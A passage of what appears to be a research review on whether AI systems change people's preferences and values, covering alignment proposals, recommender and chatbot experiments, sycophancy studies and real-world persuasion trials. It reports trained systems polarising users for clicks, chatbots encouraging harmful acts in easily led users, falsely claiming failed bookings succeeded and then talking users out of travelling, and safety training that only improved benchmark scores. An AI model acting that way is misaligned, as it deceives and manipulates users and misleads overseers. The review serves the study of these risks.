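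Yudkowsky also describes a worse possibility, in which 80 per cent of people cohere around selfishness and decide that the other 20 per cent should grow up selfish too. The system would then change people's values because the ideal it was following required it. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to rule it out in the code, because he thinks programmers who wrote in their own bill of rights would be taking over the world. His safeguard is a Last Judge, who looks at the predicted outcome and can stop the system but can't edit it. Judging the outcome would be hard because, by Yudkowsky's own account, any good future would contain something horrifying to people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. The judge would have to tell that kind of horror from the kind that should stop the system.

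Pursuing idealised preferences can change people's actual preferences even when nobody disagrees. In Railton's version, the target is what the informed person would want the actual person to want, and an informed Alice might well want the actual Alice to dread sugar. Idealised preferences also include views about methods, so an informed Alice might insist that the actual Alice be persuaded rather than frightened. This protects people who would still care about method after reflection. It does not protect someone whose idealised self cares only about results, because targeting idealised preferences is a version of "privileged reward", which counts one approved set of preferences and ignores the others.

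Yudkowsky hopes that people would choose a few comprehensible background rules over a machine that managed their lives. But he also thinks the system shouldn't argue with people or show them its reasoning, so that they work out their own philosophies. This keeps the system from persuading them, but makes it hard for them to check whether the wishes it attributes to them are theirs.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, which is that a ranking of preferences doesn't define "ideal". It doesn't specify what counts as full information or which circumstances distort a choice. Economists who discount choices made under addiction, for example, must first decide what addiction is. The standard always comes from outside the ranking, and whoever supplies it has a good deal of control over the result. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds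 that it is far from clear how to put ideal observers or extrapolated volition into practice.

### Copying the values themselves

If someone has to supply a standard anyway, designers could skip the extrapolation and give the machine human values directly. That would also remove any gain from making people easier to satisfy.

Yudkowsky's main worry about this approach is that the designers will get the list wrong. If human psychology contained 245 separate drives and the designers copied ten of them perfectly, the machine would still disregard the other 235. It might, for instance, keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. He complains that people who propose a short list of principles never include a way out in case the list is wrong. A fixed list would also end moral progress, as a superintelligence with ancient Greek values would have done. He suggests that later generations may regard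 sending children to school or keeping chimpanzees in cages as crimes.

Competition is harder to avoid than it looks, because many human values refer to the person who holds them. An astronomer wants to make a discovery *herself*. If designers copy that value word for word, the machine will try to make the discovery itself and will compete with her for the telescope. If they change the value to "that discoveries get made", the machine will have no reason to leave any for her. They could change it to "that the astronomer makes the discoveries she wants to make", but then the machine is serving her preferences again and can gain by making her want easier discoveries.

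A machine given values directly can also have its own reasons to change people. For example, it might make Alice love vegetables to protect her health. It would then be aiming for correct preferences rather than ones that are easy to satisfy.

Developers today mostly write values down in ordinary language and train models to follow the text. Edelman and colleagues think this leaves too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, for example, an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether the model should provide them, refuse, or explain the concepts. When the text comes out of long conversations with a model, it is also difficult to separate what users care about from model suggestions they happened to accept, so a model could influence the document meant to govern it.

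### The standards of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning AI systems with the norms of their role instead of with preferences. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to work out collectively. The paper argues that developers already partly align systems this way. When raters compare two replies, they are usually judging whether each is helpful or truthful, as one might judge whether something is a good knife, rather than reporting what they personally want.

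On this account, a good assistant admits that it is uncertain what someone wants. When a person faces a hard choice, such as between two careers, the assistant helps them understand the options without trying to decide which is better. It puts their values ahead of passing requests and lets those values develop without manipulating or restricting them. Alice's assistant would fail by this standard no matter how satisfied she was.

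A standard that prohibits manipulation doesn't by itself remove the reward for it, since training can still favour assistants that are good at impressing raters. The paper does, however, offer a way to remove one specific incentive. Suppose an assistant's total score is

U = Σ R( sₜ, cₜ )

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t and cₜ is the instruction in force. If teaching someone Spanish can earn at most 6 and translating a menu for them can earn 10, the assistant does better if it talks them out of learning Spanish. The paper calls this a context manipulation incentive.

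Its remedy is to make the assistant's preferences incomplete. The assistant ranks two outcomes only if the same instructions apply at the same times in both. It prefers a Spanish course worth 6 to one worth 5, and a translation worth 10 to one worth 8, but it has no preference between the better course and the better translation, so it has no reason to steer the user towards either. The idea adapts work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley on agents that neither seek nor resist being switched off. According to the paper, it remains unclear how to implement the idea at scale.

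It also covers only changes to instructions. Within the Spanish course, an assistant whose score depended on the pupil's satisfaction could still lower the pupil's ambitions until the pupil was satisfied with being able to order a coffee. Preventing this requires a measure of success that doesn't depend on the pupil's changed standards, such as a test that someone else sets.

Someone also has to set the role's norms. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of hospitals, where nurses may emphasise holistic care and patient advocacy while physicians emphasise accurate diagnosis and treatment. Averaging their preferences could lose what is distinctive about each role. Li favours involving the people affected in setting the norms, but warns that the results may then depend on which communities have the institutions to take part. A company that wanted a more permissive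 definition of a good assistant could try to influence that process instead of its individual users.

### Recording the reasons behind a preference

Edelman and colleagues want to keep people's values as the target but represent them in more detail. In a ranking of preferences, someone who puts career before family looks the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from relatives. A *thick model of value* would also record why they rank things that way and how the value relates to others. The comparison Edelman and colleagues use is a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without deciding what anyone says. They describe four ways of setting such limits:

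- accept only certain kinds of thing as values, for instance ones that are part of living well and not just a means to something else;
- require a connection to real practices or moral situations;
- test for some basic fitness, such as remaining beneficial from several points of view;
- require a new value to improve on an old one, perhaps by correcting an error or omission.

The last is the most useful against manipulation. Suppose the record shows that Alice wants to be healthy so she can see her children grow up. If she later says her health no longer bothers her, the assistant can ask what was wrong with the original reason. If nothing was, and she has simply had a lot of soothing conversations, the change fails the test.

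The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model gave people questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some people first answered that the Bible forbids abortion, but came to focus on whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two values would make someone wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

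That is an impressive level of acceptance for such a divisive subject. It doesn't show whether the interviews uncovered what people already valued or moved them towards more agreeable values, and a skilful interviewer could do either. Edelman and colleagues list how to distinguish "genuine moral assistance" from "subtle manipulation" as an open question, and describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

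Another problem for this approach is that people can easily produce reasons, even for choices they didn't make. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most didn't notice the swap and went on to explain why they had chosen that face. Some who had picked a solemn face said they liked the woman's smile. If people can sincerely justify a choice they didn't make, an assistant might be able to get a plausible reason from Alice for giving up on her health. A thick record makes manipulation harder because the system has to change the reason as well as the want, but a system with something to gain could try to change both.

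### Keeping people's options open

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that any AI system that aims only at what people intend is unsafe, because it can reshape their intentions. They want AI systems to have a separate goal of preserving people's agency, which they define as having many worthwhile goals to choose from and the ability to achieve them.

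They illustrate the problem with a simulation of someone choosing repeatedly among four options that are equally good in the long run. Random outside influences shift how much the person values each option. Without an AI, the person kept choosing all four over 10,000 steps. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whatever it estimated the person valued most, and each recommendation slightly raised that option's value. This effect was one two-hundredth the size of the random influences, but the person ended up choosing a single option.

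A small push can matter this much because random pushes mostly cancel out. Ten thousand random pushes of size 1 typically leave a net shift of about 100, while ten thousand pushes of 0.005 in the same direction add up to 50. Here, each gain also made the next recommendation more likely.

In one variation, the AI used only the person's initial values, which makes it a useful check on the proposals that fix the target at the start. The narrowing was less severe but still happened. As with path-specific objectives, removing the reward for influence didn't eliminate it. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift an option's value kept the choices open, though Mitelut and colleagues call this result trivial.

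Their formula for agency has a gap. It adds up the worth of a person's goals after an action, multiplying the worth of any goal that has declined by a penalty factor:

K = Σ Uᵢ f( gᵢ )

Here f(gᵢ) is the worth of goal i after the action, and Uᵢ is 1 if that worth hasn't fallen and ζᵢ if it has. Suppose a person has three goals worth 4 each, and an action raises one to 12 and destroys another. The total rises from 12 to 16, because the destroyed goal contributes ζ × 0, which is 0 whatever the penalty. The formula is meant to prevent the loss of options, but it scores this loss as an improvement. Subtracting a penalty for the size of each drop would fix this, but would leave open who decides what a goal is worth. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems increasingly to make these evaluations, because people's feeling of being in control is unreliable. A system that did so could gain by misjudging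 which options matter.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to avoid judging goals at all. Their system never estimates what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide range of goals a person might have, and measures the person's power as

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where C(g) is the chance, discounted for delay, that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it. (The exponent can vary, but 2 is their suggested value.) Someone who can achieve any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power, and someone who can achieve any of eight has 3. When the system adds people together, it gives most weight to those with the least power. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to approaches based on values, which they think require a machine to understand much more about what things mean to people.

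Since people's actual wants don't appear in the formula, the system gains nothing directly by changing them. It could still gain by changing how people behave when they pursue their goals. That would often be welcome, as when it teaches someone to read, but the system might also find that everyone achieves more if it makes them less inclined to interfere with one another.

The same feature keeps the measure from registering what happened to Vera. As long as the system's model predicts that she would bake perfectly well if she wanted to, rewiring her does not change her power, so the objective gives the system no reason either to rewire her or to leave her alone.

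## Whether trained AI systems learn to change their users

Training may never lead a system to change people's preferences, even when doing so would raise its score. A recommender might never try the sequence of posts that would change someone's tastes, or its training might ignore effects that take weeks to appear. Researchers have mostly studied what systems actually learn by training them on simulated users. They can read a simulated user's preferences directly, and an experiment that goes badly harms nobody, but they have to decide for themselves how a simulated user changes.

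### Recommenders that shift their audience

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Individuals may become more interested in whatever it shows them, and people who dislike what they see may leave. Driving away unpredictable users is a mild version of Wei Dai's loophole.

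Developers might expect a short-sighted learner to be safe, because training rewards it only for the result of each step. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which the learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting raises its present reward by half a point but lowers its next reward by a full point. A learner that considers only the present reward should always defect, even though this averages −0.5 points per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating.

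Basic short-sighted learners did defect, but many began to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate had set up better rewards for themselves by the time of selection, so they were more likely to survive it. The reward function never changed, so a developer who checked only that would have found nothing wrong. Q-learning, another common method, sometimes failed even without selection, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. This was apparently because it usually repeated its last action and so associated cooperating with the rewards from earlier cooperation.

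The researchers then used population-based training on a simulated news recommender. Its predictions became accurate sooner, but its users' interests also moved faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Some drift was inevitable because the simulation made users more interested in any topic the recommender put at the top. Population-based training increased the drift among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time and reduced it among less accurate ones.

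To correct this, the researchers moved learners between parallel copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had made earlier. This largely worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

### Polarising users to get more clicks

A recommender that plans ahead has a more direct incentive to change people. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It scores a point for each click. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75 per cent. This rule simplifies findings that exposure to opposing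 views on social media can polarise people.

With left-wing users, the recommender learned a routine in three stages:

1. For about the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what kind of user it had.
2. For the next quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on.
3. For the second half, it showed mainly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often.

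The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists mostly centrist articles because it could not polarise them. The middle stage makes sense because the clicks lost there can be recovered later. At the 75 per cent limit, 16 articles get as many clicks as 30 articles at 40 per cent, so the recommender can use almost half the session to show articles that few users click on.

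Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to recommend something else had its recommendations not affected users' preferences. This recommender meets that definition, since showing left-wing users a long run of right-wing articles would be pointless if it didn't change their preferences.

A much simpler rule got a similar number of clicks. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Yet each time the researchers repeated the training, the system learned the polarising routine. The simple rule also polarises people a little, since about a third of its random articles come from the opposing side, so the comparison doesn't rule out that polarisation gains some clicks. But it suggests that a platform could avoid deliberate polarisation and lose few clicks, and that training won't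 necessarily produce a less harmful strategy just because that strategy performs nearly as well.

Each simulated user consists of three click probabilities, and the paper uses "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably. The experiment therefore can't show whether a recommender would change what people value, what they believe or only what they click on.

### Predicting the shift and penalising it

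Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that developers estimate how a recommender would change people before they release it. The method has four steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer a person's current preferences from their history, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The developers can check the model by how well it predicts the next choice.
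3. Let the new recommender interact with simulated people drawn from this model, and track how their preferences develop.
4. Compare the results with changes that the developers consider safe.

They use two safe comparisons: the person's initial preferences, and the preferences the person would have developed if the recommender had chosen at random. The second is a rough inaction baseline.

Let xₜ be the item the person chooses at step t, uₜ their preferences at that step, and vₜ the preferences they would have had under a safe change. If r(x, u) is the value of item x to someone with preferences u, the distance from the safe change is

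D = Σ E[ r( xₜ, uₜ ) − r( xₜ, vₜ ) ]

The distance measures how much less the chosen items would be worth to a person with the safe preferences than to the actual user. For example, suppose a recommender turns a jazz lover into a fan of celebrity gossip. If a gossip video is worth 9 to the fan and would have been worth 2 to the jazz lover, it adds 7 to the distance.

The penalty subtracts a share of each distance from the recommender's ordinary score. With u₀ for the initial preferences and wₜ for those under random recommendations, subtracting a third of each distance leaves, at each step,

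⅓ r( xₜ, uₜ ) + ⅓ r( xₜ, u₀ ) + ⅓ r( xₜ, wₜ )

The recommender therefore has to please the person as they are, as they were, and as they would have been with a random feed. Its objective is an equal mixture of real-time, initial and natural shifts reward, which each went wrong in the cases of Bob, Derek and the clickbait reader. Mixing them doesn't remove their faults, but a recommender can no longer do well by satisfying one version of a person at the others' expense.

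To test the penalty, the researchers simulated users whose choices became more predictable as their tastes approached certain points, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift their tastes toward those points. The table gives average totals over ten-step sessions.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
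| Long-term, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty scored highest when judged by users' current preferences, which is what engagement measures. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but a company that depends on advertising revenue might disagree.

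These figures come from training and scoring the recommenders on the simulated users' true preferences, which no platform could observe. When the researchers trained on the learned model instead, the penalised recommender still did better, with a true total of 15.5 against 3.4 for the unpenalised one. But the model estimated the unpenalised total at 7.2, more than twice the true figure. It ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly understated the harm done by the worse one. That would matter to a developer deciding whether a single recommender was safe enough to release.

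A random feed is also a questionable standard of safety. In the simulation, it too shifted users' preferences, roughly in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. The researchers call these changes "natural" but accept that random recommendations only approximate having no recommender. They also say they designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change users, which it would not do in every real setting.

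### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot has many more ways to influence someone than a recommender that picks from a list. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to get a thumbs-up from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, other language models rated its replies as those users would, and training made the well-rated replies more likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

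| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approves of encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success, change the subject or raise doubts about the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure about something harmful, such as trying smoking, and will enjoy it at first | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
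| Politics | The user's question reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in models from another family, Gemma-2, including one more than three times as large.

Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most were independent and preferred good advice, while the rest were easily led and preferred encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent were easily led, the chatbot learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly.

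In a simplified example, 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and 980 approve only of good advice. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A chatbot that can distinguish the two groups gets all 1,000, so training favours learning to distinguish them. In the experiment, the users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible, but the result held without those hints. This targeting is technically personalisation, which developers usually want.

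The chatbot mostly learned to flatter or deceive users rather than to manipulate their preferences. Users in the therapy setting already wanted the drugs, and users in the political setting already held their opinions. In the advice setting, the chatbot influenced undecided people, but partly by hiding facts from them, so they might have changed their minds back if they had learned the truth.

### Remedies that backfired

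Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. Even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the chatbot's harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the chatbot's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which made it look safer than it was. Those tests were unreliable anyway, since the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original model when only 2 per cent of users were easily led.

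They then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter had trouble identifying this as harmful. Users would probably also notice it less than a false confirmation, which they would discover at the airport. If they decide not to travel, they may never learn that the booking failed.

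This result is the closest to the original argument about superintelligence. The chatbot couldn't give people the trip they wanted, so it scored better by making them want the trip less. However, a travel plan is very different from a value, and raising doubts about the weather works partly by changing people's beliefs.

When the researchers let trained models write out their reasoning before replying, the models almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while planning to deceive the user. This may not be evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it arrives at its answer.

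The simulated ratings may not resemble real ones. Williams and colleagues respond that their results matter as long as a small minority of people reward harmful replies, which seems plausible. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions. That study supports the claim about deception, but it doesn't show that models learn to change what people want.

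These experiments do not test slow change in users, because most of the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried to optimise over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and produced little additional harm. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) observes that existing reinforcement learning methods for language models consider only immediate preferences, and proposes collecting data on how people's preferences change over longer periods. Developers could use such data to penalise gradual harm. But rewarding a chatbot for how satisfied its users were months later would also lengthen its planning horizon, which carries risks.

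### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to flatter its users and agree with them, even when they are wrong. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), early work by Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues then studied whether five assistants matched users' views and copied their mistakes. Researchers have usually attributed sycophancy to training on human approval, because people often prefer a well-written reply that agrees with them.

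The best-known apparent example is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Results from automated tests and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

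This happened about five months after Williams and colleagues warned against the same kind of reward. It is the closest real-world parallel to their experiment, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the effect of the reward is hard to isolate. The episode also shows only how the model behaved, not that anyone's preferences changed.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question how much sycophancy comes from training for approval. Developers usually train a language model first on a large body of text, then on examples of good replies, and then on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on copies of three small models, released by their developers after each stage. Before any training on paired replies, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high as they did after it. That training raised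 the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One model's largest increase late in training, 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came from a later stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

These results don't completely rule out approval training as a cause of sycophancy. Larger models that had been through approval training wrote many of the example replies, so the small models may have picked up its effects from them. In all three families, the replies marked as better also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. The study also didn't cover thumbs-up ratings from people using a product, which OpenAI had added. Most likely, approval training can increase sycophancy but isn't its only source. Alice's assistant might have soothed her to some extent even without being trained on her satisfaction.

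In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the broadest recent measurement, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. In each message, someone is leaning one way on one of 30 decisions. Every model, on average, gave more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. The share of supporting arguments has shown no statistically significant change since 2024 (−0.24 percentage points a year).

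In the same study, 1,500 people used either an ordinary assistant or one instructed to be more sycophantic, and those given the more sycophantic one rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. A company competing for users might therefore gain nothing from adding more flattery if it trained on average approval. But the therapy experiment suggests that averages offer limited protection, because a model that can tell users apart can flatter only those who like it.

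All such scores depend on how researchers measure them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites one study in which asking "are you sure?" made models change 46 per cent of their answers, and another in which sycophancy scores changed substantially when users asked a question instead of making an assertion. It also reports a concern that researchers often rely on automated judges without checking them against human judgement. Conlon and Schwardmann checked their automated judge and found that its scores correlated strongly with human ratings, but their comparison of the 102 models covers only the first reply.

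A sycophantic AI system adjusts its answers to suit the user, which is not in itself preference manipulation. If sycophancy affects people's values, it may do so mainly by keeping those values from changing, as the slightly outdated assistants did in the model by Tomašev and colleagues.

### Testing whether assistants respect unusual values

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, on six behaviours that support people's control over their own lives. One test, Avoid Value Manipulation, consists of 500 messages from simulated users with very odd values, such as a strong attachment to palindromes. Each user faces a choice between this value and an ordinary benefit such as money. For instance, someone might prefer a salary of £34,543 to £40,000 because it reads the same backwards. A model does well if it accepts the value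 and helps the user act on it, and loses points if it steers them towards the ordinary benefit.

The average score was 42.1 per cent. Meta's models averaged 56.2 per cent, xAI's 52.0 and Anthropic's 25.1, even though Anthropic's did best across the six behaviours overall. The researchers chose odd values because familiar ones, such as political or religious values, involve trade-offs between people's interests, and because models might refuse to answer anything that seemed harmful. We can therefore learn little from the test about values people commonly hold.

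Despite its name, the test measures only whether a model objects to a value in a single reply, not whether it changes anyone's values. A friend who mentioned the £5,457 might be helping the user. People also disagree about such judgements. When 468 people rated a sample of replies from all six tests, their agreement with the average of the other raters was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. The language model that scored the replies agreed somewhat better with the average human rating, at 0.58.

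A sycophantic model should do well on this test, because going along with the user is usually the right answer. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that this is why the average score was higher here than for the other five behaviours. Training only for a high score could therefore make sycophancy worse, and training only against sycophancy could produce an assistant that argues with people about what they care about. A better assistant might point out the difference in salary once and then help the user take the palindrome.

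## Whether AI systems change people's values in practice

Simulated users change however their programmers decide, so only studies of real people can show whether AI systems change anyone's values. The largest such study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

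On one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest might know how much wildlife lives there. If an AI assistant pressures them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first, their factual beliefs are still accurate but their value judgement is distorted.

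A transcript rarely shows what someone authentically values, so the researchers measured the *potential* for distortion, which they define as users handing their moral judgements over to the assistant. The table gives their criteria and the rates Anthropic published in its summary of the study.

| Level | What happens in the conversation | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the assistant's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
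| Moderate | The assistant becomes the judge of right and wrong, for instance of whether the user is a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgement and may trust only the assistant's guidance | 1 in 2,100 |

A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases.

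In the moderate and severe conversations, the assistant most often passed judgement on someone's character, for example by calling a user's partner toxic. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and seldom disputed them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average where a user seemed to have adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, but this is unsurprising because the researchers often recognised these cases by the user's regret.

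Training assistants on such ratings might therefore reward them for taking over people's moral judgements. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the replies it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

The study found no clear case in its main sample of a user coming to hold a distorted value judgement. But its method could detect a case only if the user recognised the problem in the same conversation, so it would miss the most complete kind of value change, in which the user sees nothing to regret.

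### Learning a preference or creating it

Companies have a similar problem with their own records. Suppose an assistant plans meals for a thousand people. It correctly predicts their choices 60 per cent of the time in January and 85 per cent by December. Orders for spicy food also rise. At least three explanations fit, and the invented figures show the share of people who love spicy food under each.

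| Explanation | Users, January to December | Similar people without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It learned who already loved spicy food and offered them more | 40% to 40% | 40% to 40% |
| It made more people love spicy food | 40% to 70% | 40% to 40% |
| Tastes changed everywhere and it kept up | 40% to 70% | 40% to 70% |

Without a control group, researchers can't tell whether an AI assistant learned a user's preference or created it. They have to measure preferences independently of what the assistant offers, and compare users with people who didn't have the assistant. They also have to assign the assistant at random, because people who choose to use one may already differ from those who don't.

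Even this can miss personalised influence, because opposite changes in different users cancel out in the average. In persuasion experiments, researchers avoid this problem by deciding in advance which way to push each person. Nobody tells an ordinary assistant which way to push its users, so researchers have to guess what kind of change to look for.

### Opinions, after open persuasion

The best evidence concerns opinions, meaning views on particular questions such as a proposed law. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The discussions typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The four experiments included 18,978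 conversations with 6,923 people.

| Persuader | Points moved, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Returning elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI systems (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

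The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This suggests that much of the effect came from changing people's factual beliefs, which does not necessarily change their values.

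The AI also influenced behaviour more than human persuaders did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these persuasive effects wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

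### Opinions, after hidden persuasion

People rarely sit down with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour to argue about policy. Fears about AI and values more often concern hidden, gradual influence during everyday use, which Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested directly. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, a random draw put each person into one of three groups for the next eight:

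- The chatbot argued against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- The chatbot had no such instruction.
- The chatbot had no such instruction, but at the end the person had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted people's answers on a three-question scale by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden argument shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21 points.

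Part of the reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers chose the subject because it bears on jobs, money and the effects of AI, and partway through they added economic news and suggested topics to give it more chances to arise. Even so, the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in that group never encountered it. When the chatbot did mention it, its sentences on the subject typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

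More exposure didn't help much, though. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no build-up over the eight weeks. This counts against the common assumption that small pushes add up. They did in the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, where nothing made the simulated person forget a push. Real opinions seem to slip back. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. (This comparison is rough, because people's own behaviour determined which group they fell into.)

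Fading also probably exaggerates the contrast between 1 and 21 points. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people in the hidden-persuasion group had last encountered the argument days or weeks earlier. If the open effect faded to about 15 per cent of its original size, as the AI's effect did in the British follow-up, it would be around 0.05 standard deviations, close to 0.034. This is only a rough guide, because the British participants had waited months and discussed different issues.

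People who received hidden persuasion were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

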